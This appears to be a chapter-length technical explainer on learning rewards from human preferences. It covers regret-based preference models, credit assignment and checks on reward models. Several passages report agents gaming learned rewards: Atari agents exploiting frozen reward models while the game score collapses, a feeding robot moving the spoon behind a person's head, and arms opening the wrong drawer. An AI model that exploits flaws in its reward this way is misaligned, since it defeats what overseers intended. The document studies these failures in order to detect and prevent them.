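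In the task where each step costs 1, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0, bumping into a wall and staying put has −1, and a step away has −2. An agent that maximises the sum of these scores still heads straight for the goal. More generally, if the highest score in every state is exactly zero, no policy can total more than zero, and only a policy that always takes the best action reaches that total. The agent may even learn faster than from the true reward, as it did in simulations, because each score immediately shows whether the action was good.

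The trouble comes from errors in the learned scores, particularly in the constant that comparisons leave undetermined. Suppose every score in the example is 1.5 too high. Bumping into the wall now earns 0.5 points per step, so the agent can collect points forever by never finishing the task. Suppose instead that every score is 5 too low. An agent ten steps from the goal loses 50 points getting there. If it could end the task immediately with an action whose advantage is −40, such as driving into a sheep, it would lose only 45 points, so it would do that instead of reaching the goal.

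A loop is a segment that starts and ends in the same state. In general, the agent avoids ending the task if the best loop has a positive total score, and tries to end it if the total is negative. This does little harm when it matches what the task requires, but can ruin the policy when it doesn't. In a preprint of the same paper, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) compared treating the learned scores as rewards with taking the highest-scoring action in each state. Performance differed in 75 of 1,080 simulated runs, and the loop rule correctly predicted which method would do better in 73 of those.

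Including transitions after the end of the task, with their reward fixed at zero, brought the highest score in each state closer to zero but didn't remove the bias. Always taking the highest-scoring action removes it, because adding the same constant to every action's score doesn't change their ranking. It also makes the reinforcement-learning stage unnecessary. But this method is right only if people judge by regret. The result also applies to only one environment, because moving the kitchen counter changes which action is best, even though it doesn't change how bad it is to break a glass.

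The 2024 paper also applies this reasoning to chat systems. Their developers typically collect preferences between single replies and train the model to get a high score for its next reply, without counting the turns that follow. Ignoring those turns is hard to justify if the score is a reward, but makes sense if it is an advantage, which already includes the reply's effect on them. The training procedure is the same under both interpretations. Knox and colleagues nevertheless warn against simply trusting the partial return model, because the bias towards or away from ending a task occurred often in their experiments.

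### What raters might judge instead

The regret model assumes that raters can recognise optimal behaviour. The delivery game partly tested this assumption, because its designers made bad moves easy to spot but the best route hard to work out. However, a person can learn the rules of a small grid in a few minutes, while the owner of a robot with two long arms may not know whether it should clear the plates or the glasses from a table first.

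Luck also makes preferences harder to interpret. If a pile of glasses collapses one time in three but survives in this clip, a rater who judges decisions will mark the robot down, while one who judges outcomes will be pleased with the time saved. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on how researchers train them and present the clips. For raters who judge outcomes but also consider where a segment starts and ends, they suggest using the deterministic formula for regret even when transitions are random, because it includes the effects of luck.

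In the preference model that Assmus and colleagues use for SP3O, raters only guess how the agent they are watching will do after the clip, so they don't need to know the best policy. Suppose two clips start from the same point, and the robot piles up glasses in one and carries them two at a time in the other. Piling saves 6 points within the clip, but the pile will later collapse and lose 8 points if the robot leaves it alone. The robot could still take the pile apart, which would lose 7 points. If the two runs are otherwise equally good and there is no discounting, the three models make these predictions.

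| What the rater is assumed to count | Score of piling minus score of careful carrying | Chance of preferring piling |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards in the clip (partial return) | 6 | 99.8% |
| Rewards plus the best possible future (regret) | 6 − 7 = −1 | 27% |
| Rewards plus this robot's expected future (SP3O) | 6 − 8 = −2 | 12% |

The regret model is the more lenient of the last two because an ideal robot would notice the problem and fix it. A rater who has watched this robot repeatedly break glasses has little reason to expect the same of it. But answers based on the robot's current ability go out of date, because the same clip should be rated higher once the robot learns to take piles apart. SP3O collects new answers for each reference policy, whereas a reward model trained on every stored answer would mix judgements of a clumsy robot with those of a skilled one.

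The SP3O model also ignores where a segment starts, so a robot that begins with an almost clear table gets credit for starting there. The delivery data suggest that people make some allowance for the starting point. Knox and colleagues tried a similar model on that task, which added the value of the best possible future but ignored the starting point. It never led to better policies than the regret model, though this doesn't test whether people predict the future of the particular agent they are watching.

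### Getting raters to follow a model

Instead of looking for a model that fits people, researchers can try to make people's answers fit the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested three ways of doing this in the delivery game:

- **Showing the numbers.** The screen displayed each segment's partial return or regret, without telling people to use it. The three groups, including a control group that saw no numbers, had 50 to 65 participants each.
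- **Training.** Participants learned to calculate the total so far, or the highest final score still possible, and practised with feedback. For segments with the same start, ranking by the highest possible final score is the same as ranking by regret. Each group had ten people.
- **Changing the question.** The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The others answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Each group had nine people.

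The table shows how often people's answers agreed with an error-free version of the model that the researchers were aiming for.

| Method | Partial return: control → influenced | Regret: control → influenced |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Changing the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

All the changes were statistically significant except the slight fall in the last cell. In each control group, regret matched more answers than partial return did, which supports the earlier finding but also left regret less room to improve. Showing people the numbers requires knowing the true reward, so it only demonstrates that people can be influenced. Changing the question requires nothing extra, and a ten-point gain from a few words suggests that designers of rating tasks should choose the wording carefully.

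The training result is less certain than the percentages suggest. The significance tests treated each answer as a separate observation, although each group's answers came from only ten people. The researchers also replaced participants who failed the comprehension or attention checks, removing 9 of 19 from both the control and partial return groups but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. The people who remained in each group may therefore have differed in more than their training.

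Closer agreement with a model didn't guarantee better policies either. Training people to follow regret improved the policies that the regret model learned, but the partial return model performed poorly even when people were trained to follow partial return. This was probably because too few of the randomly chosen segments ended early, and adding 50 artificial comparisons with early endings helped. With larger training sets, the partial return model did better with answers from people trained on regret than with answers from people trained on partial return.

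### Measuring preferences or giving instructions

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they change how people use their own reward function to answer preference questions, without changing the function itself. Their experiments can't really test this, because the participants had no stake in the deliveries and the researchers told them what everything was worth. Nobody knows a real robot owner's reward function in advance, and training the owner could change what they report wanting.

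The risk depends on what raters learn in training. Raters who are asked "Which clip shows better decisions?" know which judgement to make but must still decide how bad a broken glass is. Telling them to favour an upright robot, as the 2017 researchers did for the ant, supplies part of the goal. Practice with right and wrong answers can unintentionally do the same, because someone has to decide which answers are right. If a chipped glass is marked as trivial in every practice example, raters may learn that along with the method.

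Participants also rated how often they agreed that the path their rule favoured was the better one. On a seven-point scale, people trained on partial return gave an average of 4.2, and those trained on regret gave 6.3. The partial-return group was often applying a rule that it didn't personally endorse. Its answers could still be useful, as long as the program treats them as reports of what happened inside a clip and not as judgments of which behaviour people want overall.

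Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest teaching people the method with one reward function, then collecting their preferences in a task with a different one. If their answers followed the new reward, this would show that they had learned a way of judging rather than a set of values. A developer could also ask untrained owners to compare complete runs by two robots, one taught by trained raters and the other by untrained raters. If owners preferred the second robot, the training would have made the raters' answers more consistent but produced a worse robot.

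### Choosing a model for clips and whole runs

Evidence from one small game suggests that regret better describes how people judge short clips that start or end in different situations. But regret is also harder to use, because the program has to estimate V\* and Q\* again whenever the learned reward changes. In the delivery game, Knox and colleagues managed this with a reward built from six known features and a library of policies computed beforehand. They didn't try it with neural-network rewards. For a robot with a camera, it may be more practical to ask people about the quality of decisions, learn the scores in the ordinary way and treat them as advantages. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point to contrastive preference learning, which uses the regret model to train a policy directly and so avoids those repeated estimates.

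The SP3O model is more plausible when raters can't tell what the best behaviour would be but can predict what this agent will do next, provided their answers are recent. Partial return suits clips whose good and bad effects all appear before the end, such as a clip of a single grasp. It can also suit raters who have learned to judge only the partial return, but then other comparisons have to cover the delayed effects.

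For whole trajectories, the choice often disappears. If A and B start in the same state and end in the same state, and transitions are deterministic, the start and end values cancel:

$$\text{regret}(B)-\text{regret}(A)=\Sigma(A)-\Sigma(B)$$

Here each sum covers the whole trajectory, so it is the return. The end states can differ if both runs have finished, because no further reward is possible and both end values are zero. Both models then predict the same answers, but the return is much easier to calculate, so a developer who can reset the table to the same arrangement before each run should compare complete runs and use the return. If the runs can finish at different times, the reward after the end should stay fixed at zero.

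When transitions are random, the return and regret models differ again, because a careless run that happens to break nothing has both a high return and a high regret. The question put to annotators should therefore match the model. Researchers using the return model should ask which run turned out better, and collect enough runs for good and bad luck to average out.

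## Dividing a verdict on the whole among the steps

When a rater prefers one ten-minute run of table-clearing to another, the reward model has to divide that verdict among the 600 steps in each run. Working out which steps were responsible for the verdict is called *credit assignment*.

### Many step scores fit the same answers

Suppose the robot has two arms, and in the recorded runs it happened to pile up glasses only with its left arm and carry them two at a time only with its right. As before, piling saves time worth 6 points and the collapse loses 8, so raters prefer the careful runs by 2 points, or 88% of the time. If careful carrying with the right arm scores 0, these preferences show only that using the left arm and piling are together worth −2, so at least three rewards fit them equally well.

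| Score for using the left arm | Score for piling | Total when the left arm piles (recorded) | Total when the right arm piles (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| −2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| −8 | +6 | −2 | +6 |

Only the first of the three rewards is correct. A robot trained on the third learns to pile up glasses with its right arm. Collecting more preferences between the same two kinds of run can't distinguish the three rewards, but comparisons that include right-arm piling can.

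Real runs contain many more steps, which leaves far more ways to divide the verdict among them. Which division a neural network learns depends partly on which steps it treats as similar.

Some of the ambiguity is harmless, because two rewards that give every possible run the same total rank all policies in the same order, however they spread that total over the steps. For example, if every pile collapses, the best policy is the same whether the robot loses 8 points when it builds the pile at second 210 or when the pile falls at second 400.

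But suppose the pile falls in only one run out of three. The penalty at second 210 should then be a third of 8, or about 2.7 points, which is less than the 6 points gained. If the reward model deducts the full 8 points there, the robot gives up a shortcut that would gain about 3.3 points on average. Wrong step scores do harm when they add up to the right totals for the runs that raters compared but not for the runs that the trained robot later produces.

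### What one label per trajectory can teach

The size of this risk depends on what the recordings cover. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, compared two kinds of feedback. *Process supervision* gives a reward at every step, and *outcome supervision* gives only the total for the whole trajectory. Their method for outcome supervision fits a reward model whose step scores add up to the recorded totals. It then treats those scores as real rewards in any algorithm that learns from recordings. Up to a constant, the error in the estimated average return of a policy π is at most

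$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here n is the number of recorded trajectories, |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions, δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails, and total reward lies between 0 and 1. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, over all steps, states and actions, of the probability that π reaches the state and takes the action at that step to the probability that the recorded behaviour does. In the two-arm example, the recordings contain no right-arm piling, so C is infinite for a policy that piles with the right arm, and the bound gives no guarantee.

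C concerns coverage of single steps, whereas researchers had generally expected outcome supervision to require coverage of whole trajectories. Suppose the recorded robot chose at random between two actions at each step, its choices didn't affect what it faced next, and the best policy always takes the first action. Each step of the best policy appears in half the recordings, so C = 2. Its complete trajectory appears on average once in 2^H recordings, or once in about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ for H = 600.

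A simple case shows why single steps can be enough. Suppose the reward model gives the right total for every run that the recorded policy could produce. Two runs may reach the same half-cleared table by different routes, and either could then continue in the same ways. The model's errors up to that point must add up to the same amount on both routes, because otherwise the same continuation would give a wrong total on at least one of them. Each state therefore has a single accumulated error, and each step's error is the change in that amount from one state to the next. These changes cancel over a new run made of familiar steps, so any remaining mistakes in dividing the credit are harmless and the new total is also right.

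The argument holds only if the state records everything relevant. If the state doesn't include whether a glass is already chipped, the program can't distinguish a table with a chipped glass from an otherwise identical table with an intact one.

Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is no harder than process supervision, apart from factors that are polynomial in H, and argue that any larger gap in practice probably comes from weak algorithms. But polynomial factors can still be large. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) calculated how many trajectories are needed when each step's reward is between 0 and 1, so that returns run from 0 to H. With good coverage and one noisy numerical label per trajectory, about H⁴/ε² trajectories are enough to come within ε of the best return, and on some tasks no algorithm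 can manage with substantially fewer. Jia and colleagues scale the total reward to 1, so the powers of H in the two papers aren't directly comparable.

A rough calculation gives the same power of H. Suppose the robot chooses between two actions at each step, and the random error in a label can be as large as the return, about H. After n attempts, the estimated difference between the two actions is off by about H/√n at each step. The robot may choose wrongly wherever the true difference is smaller than that, which can reduce the return by H²/√n over H steps. Setting this loss equal to ε gives n = H⁴/ε².

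Ren and Xie cite a minimum of about H³/ε² trajectories for learning from rewards at every step. By that comparison, outcome labels require H times as many trajectories, or leave an error √H times as large with the same number.

### Why preferences can cost much more

Ren and Xie also prove that an algorithm learning from comparisons keeps the leading H²/√n rate, up to constants that depend on the preference model. These constants can be enormous. The main one multiplies the number of comparisons by 1 + 1/α, where

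$$\alpha=\frac{\gamma^2}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{\gamma H}}{(1+e^{\gamma H})^2}$$

and γ measures how sharply raters respond to a difference in return (γ = 1 in the earlier Bradley–Terry formula). With γ = 1, the multiplier is about 44,000 for H = 10 and 5 × 10¹⁷ for H = 40. The cause is the flat ends of the logistic curve, which also produced the exponential factor for thumbs-up feedback on segments.

The formula assumes the widest possible gap, between a run worth 0 and a run worth H, so it may be far too pessimistic when a program pairs similar runs. The multiplier is also smaller if raters are less sure about long runs. With γ = 2/H, raters prefer the better run only 88% of the time even at the widest gap, and the multiplier falls to about 480 for H = 10 and 7,600 for H = 40.

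### When every step has to succeed

So far the outcome has been a sum of step rewards, but some tasks succeed only if every step does. An example is a lock with H switches, each with two positions, where the label records only whether the lock opened. Random settings open it once in 2^H attempts on average, and a failure gives almost no information about which switches were wrong. Ren and Xie prove that learning from such recordings may take about 2^H trajectories, even though each correct setting appears in about half of them. A label for every switch would reveal the whole code in one attempt, since a wrong position identifies the right one.

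The table shows the three growth rates for ε = 1, without constants or logarithms.

| Feedback | H = 10 | H = 40 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward at every step (H³) | 1,000 | 64,000 | 64-fold |
| One number per trajectory (H⁴) | 10,000 | 2,560,000 | 256-fold |
| Success only if every step succeeds (2^H) | 1,024 | 1.1 trillion | about a billion-fold |

If the acceptable loss is a fixed percentage of the maximum return, the figures in the first two rows grow only 4-fold and 16-fold. In the third case, by Ren and Xie's formula, bringing the expected loss in success probability below 1/8 takes at least 256 trajectories for H = 10 and at least about 275 billion for H = 40.

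Raters can sometimes avoid this problem by judging partial progress, which behaves much more like a sum. For example, they can prefer a failed attempt that got nine switches right over one that got only two. They can't do this if all they see is that the door stayed locked both times.

### Letting the reward model weigh the steps

The theory assumes that the fitting procedure can find good step scores. With a few hundred answers and a large network, extra assumptions about which steps matter can help. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, changed the reward model in two ways. First, the score for a step depends on everything in the segment up to that point, so the model can penalise a robot for returning to the same fork a third time. Second, each step gets a weight that depends on the whole segment, including what happens later. The segment's score is the weighted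 sum

$$S(A)=\sum_{t=1}^{L} w_t\,\hat r_t$$

which replaces the plain sum in the Bradley–Terry formula. The weights come from the network's attention mechanism, which calculates how strongly each step influences the others, and they add up to 1. The segment's score is therefore an average, and doubling the length of a segment doesn't automatically double the gap between two options.

Kim and colleagues labelled between 100 and 1,000 pairs per task themselves. In recordings of a four-legged robot in a maze, the weights rose sharply when the robot made the turn towards the goal and when it flipped over. Across four maze tasks, the method's average score was 49, compared with 20 for an ordinary reward model and 59 for the true reward. A one-legged robot also learned a double backflip from 300 comparisons. An ordinary reward model failed at this because it does not track how many rotations the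 robot has completed.

Some of the reported advantage may come from how the comparison method was implemented. On one hopping task, Kim and colleagues reported a score of 12 for the ordinary reward model and 85 for theirs. Gao, Fang and colleagues (2024) reimplemented both models in *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* and obtained scores of 64 and 77. They note that choices such as how to normalise the rewards can have a large effect.

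During training, the policy also receives only the step scores, not the weights. A key moment can have a large weight in explaining the rater's choice without having a large score.

Verma and Metcalf's Hindsight PRIOR uses the weights from a separate network to shape the step scores.

1. A network learns to predict the robot's next state from the steps so far. This doesn't require any preferences.
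2. For each segment that a rater has compared, the program reads off how much attention the network pays to each step when it makes its prediction.
3. The program adds up the reward model's current scores for the segment and divides this total among the steps in proportion to the attention.
4. Training pulls the step scores towards these targets while also fitting the preferences.

If a clip has a total reward of 6 and one step receives 30% of the attention, the target for that step is 1.8. Verma and Metcalf assume that the steps that best predict what follows are also the ones people notice when judging behaviour. On simulated robot-arm tasks, their method had an average success score of 0.66, compared with 0.56 for PEBBLE, the preference-learning method it builds on. Dividing the total equally among the steps did only about as well as PEBBLE, so the improvement depended on the attention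 weights. Because the preferences were generated by a script, these experiments couldn't test the assumption about people.

Attention weights are also never negative, so every step in a clip with a positive total gets a positive target, even a mistake. If the robot builds a precarious pile during an otherwise excellent clip, that step may receive a large share of the credit because it strongly predicts what follows. Only preferences about other clips can correct this.

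### Separating a decision from its luck

Gao and colleagues study the opposite problem, where a good result makes a bad decision look good. In their example, a safe action always earns 0, and a risky one leads to a reward 10% of the time and a penalty 90% of the time. The raters' four comparisons happen to include the risky action five times, with good results in three. When a lucky attempt wins a comparison, an ordinary reward model can credit the risky action as well as the good result. In all 500 training runs, the model predicted every preference correctly, but in almost half the runs it scored the risky action above the safe one.

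Their method, Hindsight Preference Learning, scores an action together with what followed.

1. A network trained on a large set of recordings without preferences learns to compress the next k steps into a short code.
2. The reward model receives the state, the action and this code, and the program fits it to the preferences in the usual way.
3. To score an action for training, the program draws many codes for what might follow, with the frequencies seen in the large set of recordings, and averages the rewards.

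Suppose the risky action scores +1 when it turns out well and −1 when it doesn't. Its average score would be 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 with the frequencies in the labelled pairs, but with the true frequencies it is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and the robot learns to avoid it. In the same test, this method consistently scored the safe action higher.

Gao and colleagues used human preferences from Kim and colleagues for walking robots and a simulated hand, and scripted preferences for robot-arm tasks. The largest gain was on a task in which the hand turns a pen, where the new method scored 71, the ordinary reward model 14 and Preference Transformer 11. The new method did worse than the ordinary model on one of the four walking and hopping datasets, and every method scored close to zero on a hammering task. Looking further ahead generally helped up to a point, after which performance fluctuated or fell, probably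 because long futures are hard to compress. The averages also reflect how the recorded robots behaved after each action, so they go out of date as the robot improves, as do the predictions in the SP3O model.

### Using whole segments to train the policy

*PAWS* avoids single-step scores when it updates the policy. It treats the learned step scores as advantages, following Knox and colleagues, and adds them up over each recorded segment. The robot then learns by imitating those segments, and every action in a segment τ gets the same weight,

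$$w(\tau)=\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_{t}\hat A(s_t,a_t)\right)$$

With λ = 1, the actions in a clip with a total of 3 count about 7.4 times as much as those in a clip with a total of 1. A small λ concentrates training on a few highly rated clips. The program therefore sets λ so that a fixed share of the data, such as 10%, effectively contributes.

On ten simulated robot-arm tasks with 500 scripted preferences, PAWS succeeded 78% of the time, while versions that weighted each action by its own score succeeded 63–67% of the time. With the reward model held fixed, shortening the segments used to update the policy from 64 steps to 8 lowered success from 78% to 64%. This suggests that the reward model's scores were more reliable when summed over a segment than when used for individual actions.

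In a small additional test, ten people each compared 50 pairs for each of two tasks. On door-opening, the better version of PAWS succeeded 86% of the time and Preference Transformer 77%. On button-pressing, the two were nearly equal, at 57% and 55%.

The experiments suited the method because the recordings came from four policies of different skill, which made most segments good or bad throughout. But if the table-clearing robot carries nine plates well and then drops a glass, PAWS gives all those actions the same weight. The paper acknowledges that finer weights would be better for such mixed segments.

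### Asking people to label the steps

A more direct solution is to ask people about each step. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues did this for mathematics in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). People gave about 800,000 labels to the steps of 75,000 written solutions. The resulting reward model scored a new solution by multiplying the estimated probabilities that each step was correct. This assumes that every step has to succeed, so a solution with forty steps, each 98% likely to be correct, scores only 45%.

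The researchers used the model trained on step labels to choose among as many as 1,860 solutions per problem. It chose a correct one for 78.2% of the test problems, compared with 72.4% for a model trained on whether final answers were correct. The two models had different training data, but step labels also did better in a smaller experiment with matched data. The researchers didn't use either model to train the system that wrote the solutions.

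Step labels are expensive, so later methods often estimate them automatically. A program can let the current policy finish the task many times from a given step and count the successes. Jia and colleagues prove that the *change* in expected success at each step (the policy's advantage) is a valid reward, but that the expected success itself may not be.

Suppose a robot has a 60% chance of finishing its task from the start. On route A, its chance is 50% after the first action, 50% after the second, and 100% after a difficult third action that it rarely tries. On route B, its chance is 80% after each of three actions. If the reward for each action is the chance of finishing after it, A totals 2.0 and B totals 2.4, so the robot learns B, which fails one time in five. If the reward is instead the change in that chance, A totals 0.4 and B totals 0.2, which correctly favors A, the route that always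 finishes.

For the table-clearing robot, a cheaper option would be to ask the rater to click on the moment that decided the comparison. One click among 600 seconds can carry up to 9.2 bits, compared with one bit for the preference. But the rater may click on second 400, when the pile collapsed, instead of second 210, when the robot built it. The click shows what the rater disliked, and the program still has to work out what caused it. (Approving single steps can also discourage long-range reward hacking, which is a separate reason to use it.)

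### Step credit for language-model agents

Language-model agents often learn from an automatic check of whether they completed the task. A common training method samples a group of attempts at the same task and favours the more successful ones. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *TRCA* that this method gives little guidance early in training. With a small language model, 96.5% of the first attempts failed, and 85.6% of the groups had no successful attempt, so the model had no difference in outcome to learn from. Yet human annotators and an AI judge found that 72.2% of the actions in failed attempts were still informative, for example because they used a valid command or made some progress.

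Several recent methods get step credit by comparing attempts that pass through similar states. For example, GraphGPO merges attempts into a graph of states and credits steps according to how they relate to successful endings. Such methods have little to work with when success is rare. TRCA instead uses checklists that a language model writes for each type of task before training. They cover three things:

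- **Evidence:** the action revealed something relevant, such as where a mug is.
- **Execution:** the action completed part of the task, such as washing the mug.
- **Invalidity:** the environment couldn't carry out the command.

At every step, one reward adds points for the first two and subtracts points for the third. A second reward, for "breakthroughs", gives points only the first time an attempt satisfies an item. Training combines both rewards with the final outcome and compares each step with others taken in similar situations.

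With the small model, TRCA completed 92.0% of text-based household tasks, compared with 77.9% for a standard method that used only outcomes. GraphGPO, the best competing method, reached 91.7%, which is well within the variation between runs. On a simulated shopping site, the success rates were 78.4% for TRCA, 75.5% for GraphGPO and 71.4% for the outcome-only method. Assigning credit to individual steps therefore helped considerably, but the evidence that TRCA's checklist method is better than GraphGPO is weaker. The rewards came from the environment and automatic checklists, not from human preferences, so a mistake in a checklist becomes a mistake in the reward.

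The first reward also gives an agent points each time it satisfies the same item, so an agent could collect points by repeating an action that looks useful. The total from the breakthrough reward has a fixed limit, however long the attempt lasts. Zhang and colleagues gave the breakthrough reward 80% of the weight. Using it alone lowered success on the household tasks from 92.0% to 88.3%, perhaps because this also removes the penalty for invalid commands.

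## Checking the reward model while the agent trains

A mistake in a learned reward may do no harm until training steers the agent towards it. In one 2017 test, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, a video version of table tennis, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score them, so it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same shots. The reward model had captured only part of the goal. The early clips came from an untrained player, so they probably showed many missed balls and few winning shots.

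Tests on stored comparisons can miss this kind of error. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that accurate predictions about the behaviour raters compared don't guarantee accurate scores for the behaviour that training produces. Suppose the table-clearing robot puts the dishes on the floor in 1% of the recorded runs. Raters dislike this, but the reward model has mostly learned that an empty table is good, so it gives these runs high scores. If a developer tests the model on random pairs, only about 2% of the pairs contain exactly one such run. Even if the model gets all of these pairs wrong, its accuracy falls by about 2 percentage points. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more common, and the robot may end up putting the dishes on the floor most of the time.

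### Training against a frozen reward model

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, examined the problem in nine games. Their agents first imitated an expert player, then trained with a reward model fitted to up to 6,800 comparisons of 25-step clips. In most experiments, a program with access to the game score made the comparisons. The combination outperformed imitation alone in seven games. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where points are rare, agents without demonstrations made no progress.

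The researchers then froze reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. None of the new agents did significantly better than the original ones, even though a finished reward model ought to make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, they did much worse. The agents found loopholes in the reward models, and the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed.

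In the original runs, new comparisons kept arriving, so the annotator could vote against a loophole once the agent used it regularly. Ibarz and colleagues found that agents persistently exploited the reward model only when it was frozen. Performance sometimes dropped temporarily in ordinary runs too, especially when the labels contained mistakes.

Continued labelling can't correct behaviour that the raters encourage. In Pong and Breakout, the raters cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, and the resulting reward sometimes made it worthwhile for the agent to drop the ball and get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, the raters punished deaths, which the game score ignores, and the agent became passive.

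### Rewards based on incidental features

More data doesn't necessarily prevent these errors. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) fitted reward models to 52,326 simulated comparisons for each of three robot tasks. They tested the models on pairs from 60 new trajectories, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

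| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded spoons approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favour a smaller signed distance, which becomes negative once the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun, partly because high speed was slightly correlated with reward in the recordings. The training algorithm had maximised a faulty learned reward, which gave this spinning an average return of 45, compared with 3.4 for the policy trained on the true reward.

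Removing irrelevant inputs, such as the arm's joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching policy. Removing a relevant input badly hurt a feeding policy, which succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model could observe the food particles and 4% when it couldn't. Errors in the preferences also hurt policies without lowering test accuracy. One reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy produced a worse policy than another with 98.5% that had learned from less data.

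### When success and failure rise together

A particular failure can become more common even while accuracy and task success both look good. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using the general-purpose reward model from *Robometer* (2026), which learns from trajectory comparisons. Success rose from 17% to 27%, but the share of runs in which the robot failed and opened the wrong drawer rose from 14% to 25%. Training on the simulator's record of success raised success by a similar amount and left wrong-drawer failures almost unchanged. On a physical arm, the policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24% of trials, compared with 10% for those trained on the simulator's record.

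Before training, Robometer had seemed accurate. If we pick one success and one failure at random, it gave the success a higher score 85% of the time. But against wrong-drawer failures alone, the figure was only 54%, barely better than chance. The overall figure is a weighted average:

$$A=\lambda A_{\text{wrong}}+(1-\lambda)A_{\text{other}}$$

where λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong drawer. Here λ was about 0.17, so the result was 0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85. Most of the other failures were easy to recognise because the robot made little progress.

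To predict which outcomes will spread, Luo and colleagues use a standard result about training with a penalty for departing from the initial policy. If the penalty has strength β, the best policy gives each trajectory τ the probability

$$\pi_\beta(\tau)\propto\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{\hat r(\tau)/\beta}$$

where π₀ is the initial policy and r̂(τ) is the trajectory's score. Suppose the runs that end with dishes on the floor make up 1% of the total and score 6 points above all the others. With β = 1, their share rises to 80%, since 0.01 × e⁶ is about 4 and the other runs contribute 0.99.

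Under a strong penalty, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average score is above the average for all runs. In the drawer task, successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all runs 0.32. Successes and wrong-drawer failures therefore both became more common, while runs that achieved little became less common. Wrong-drawer failures increased even though the reward model scored them below successes on average.

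### Held-out accuracy by length and difference

The easiest check is to measure the reward model's accuracy on comparisons it wasn't fitted to. Christiano and colleagues held out some comparisons and adjusted the fitting to keep the error on them close to the training error. For a long task, it is safer to hold out whole trajectories, as Tien and colleagues did, because two clips from the same run can be nearly identical.

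The results should also be broken down. Suppose the table-clearing model is right on 900 of 1,000 held-out pairs (the numbers are invented).

| Type of pair | Number | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short clips, clear difference | 600 | 594 | 99% |
| Short clips, small difference | 100 | 65 | 65% |
| Whole runs, clear difference | 200 | 194 | 97% |
| Whole runs, small difference | 100 | 47 | 47% |

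The reward model is 90% accurate overall, but only 56% accurate on close pairs and no better than chance on close whole runs. As the robot improves, its attempts become more alike. If four-fifths of the new pairs are close, overall accuracy falls to about 65%, even though the reward model hasn't changed.

The developer shouldn't use the model's own scores to decide which pairs are close, because the scores may be far apart and still rank the pair wrongly. A separate group of raters could vote on each pair to identify the close ones. Low accuracy on close pairs should also be compared with the accuracy a perfect model would get. If each rater chooses the better run only 60% of the time, a perfect model will agree with a single rater 60% of the time, and with the majority of five independent raters 68% of the time.

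Some mistakes on pairs of clips with similar rewards don't hurt the agent's performance. In the driving game Enduro, Ibarz and colleagues found that the reward model's loss was more than four times the lowest possible value. Points accumulate continuously with speed, so many clips differed by a single point, and the model failed to capture those differences. It did learn to penalize crashes, and the agent played well.

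A reward model's accuracy can differ between short and long intervals. In Qbert, a model fitted to human answers couldn't distinguish small amounts of progress within 25 steps, but its total reward over 1,000 steps followed the game score well. For a ten-minute job, a developer would want to know whether errors cancel like this or build up. Errors over short intervals can be dangerous even if they cancel over longer ones, because an agent may exploit rewards that come at slightly the wrong time.

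Held-out accuracy detects a reward model that has learned too little from the comparisons, but it misses errors on behaviour that the comparisons don't contain. Its usefulness also depends heavily on the test set. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found in language-model experiments that accuracy on a standard benchmark was negatively correlated with how much a reward model improved the policy. Accuracy on examples from the policy's own training data was more informative.

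### Disagreement among reward models

Christiano and colleagues chose queries by measuring how much several reward models disagreed, and the same measure can be used to monitor the agent during training. If the models' scores for the agent's latest runs suddenly diverge, the agent is probably behaving in ways unfamiliar to the models. This check needs no new human answers and can run continuously.

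Disagreement among reward models doesn't reveal errors they all share. If the spoon approaches from the front in every recording, all the models may learn to reward signed distance. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues saw a shared error in a small game where an agent earns a point the first time it waters each tomato. A standard method used five reward models and requested preferences for the pairs of trajectories on which the models disagreed most. Visiting more tomatoes was always better in these comparisons, so after 1,800 answers the learned reward gave points for every visit, not just the first, and the agent stayed at one tomato.

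Agreement between reward models from different developers doesn't prove that they are right, either. Luo and colleagues repeated the drawer experiment with a second reward model, RoboReward-8B, and wrong-drawer failures rose by about the same amount.

### New comparisons and the highest-scoring runs

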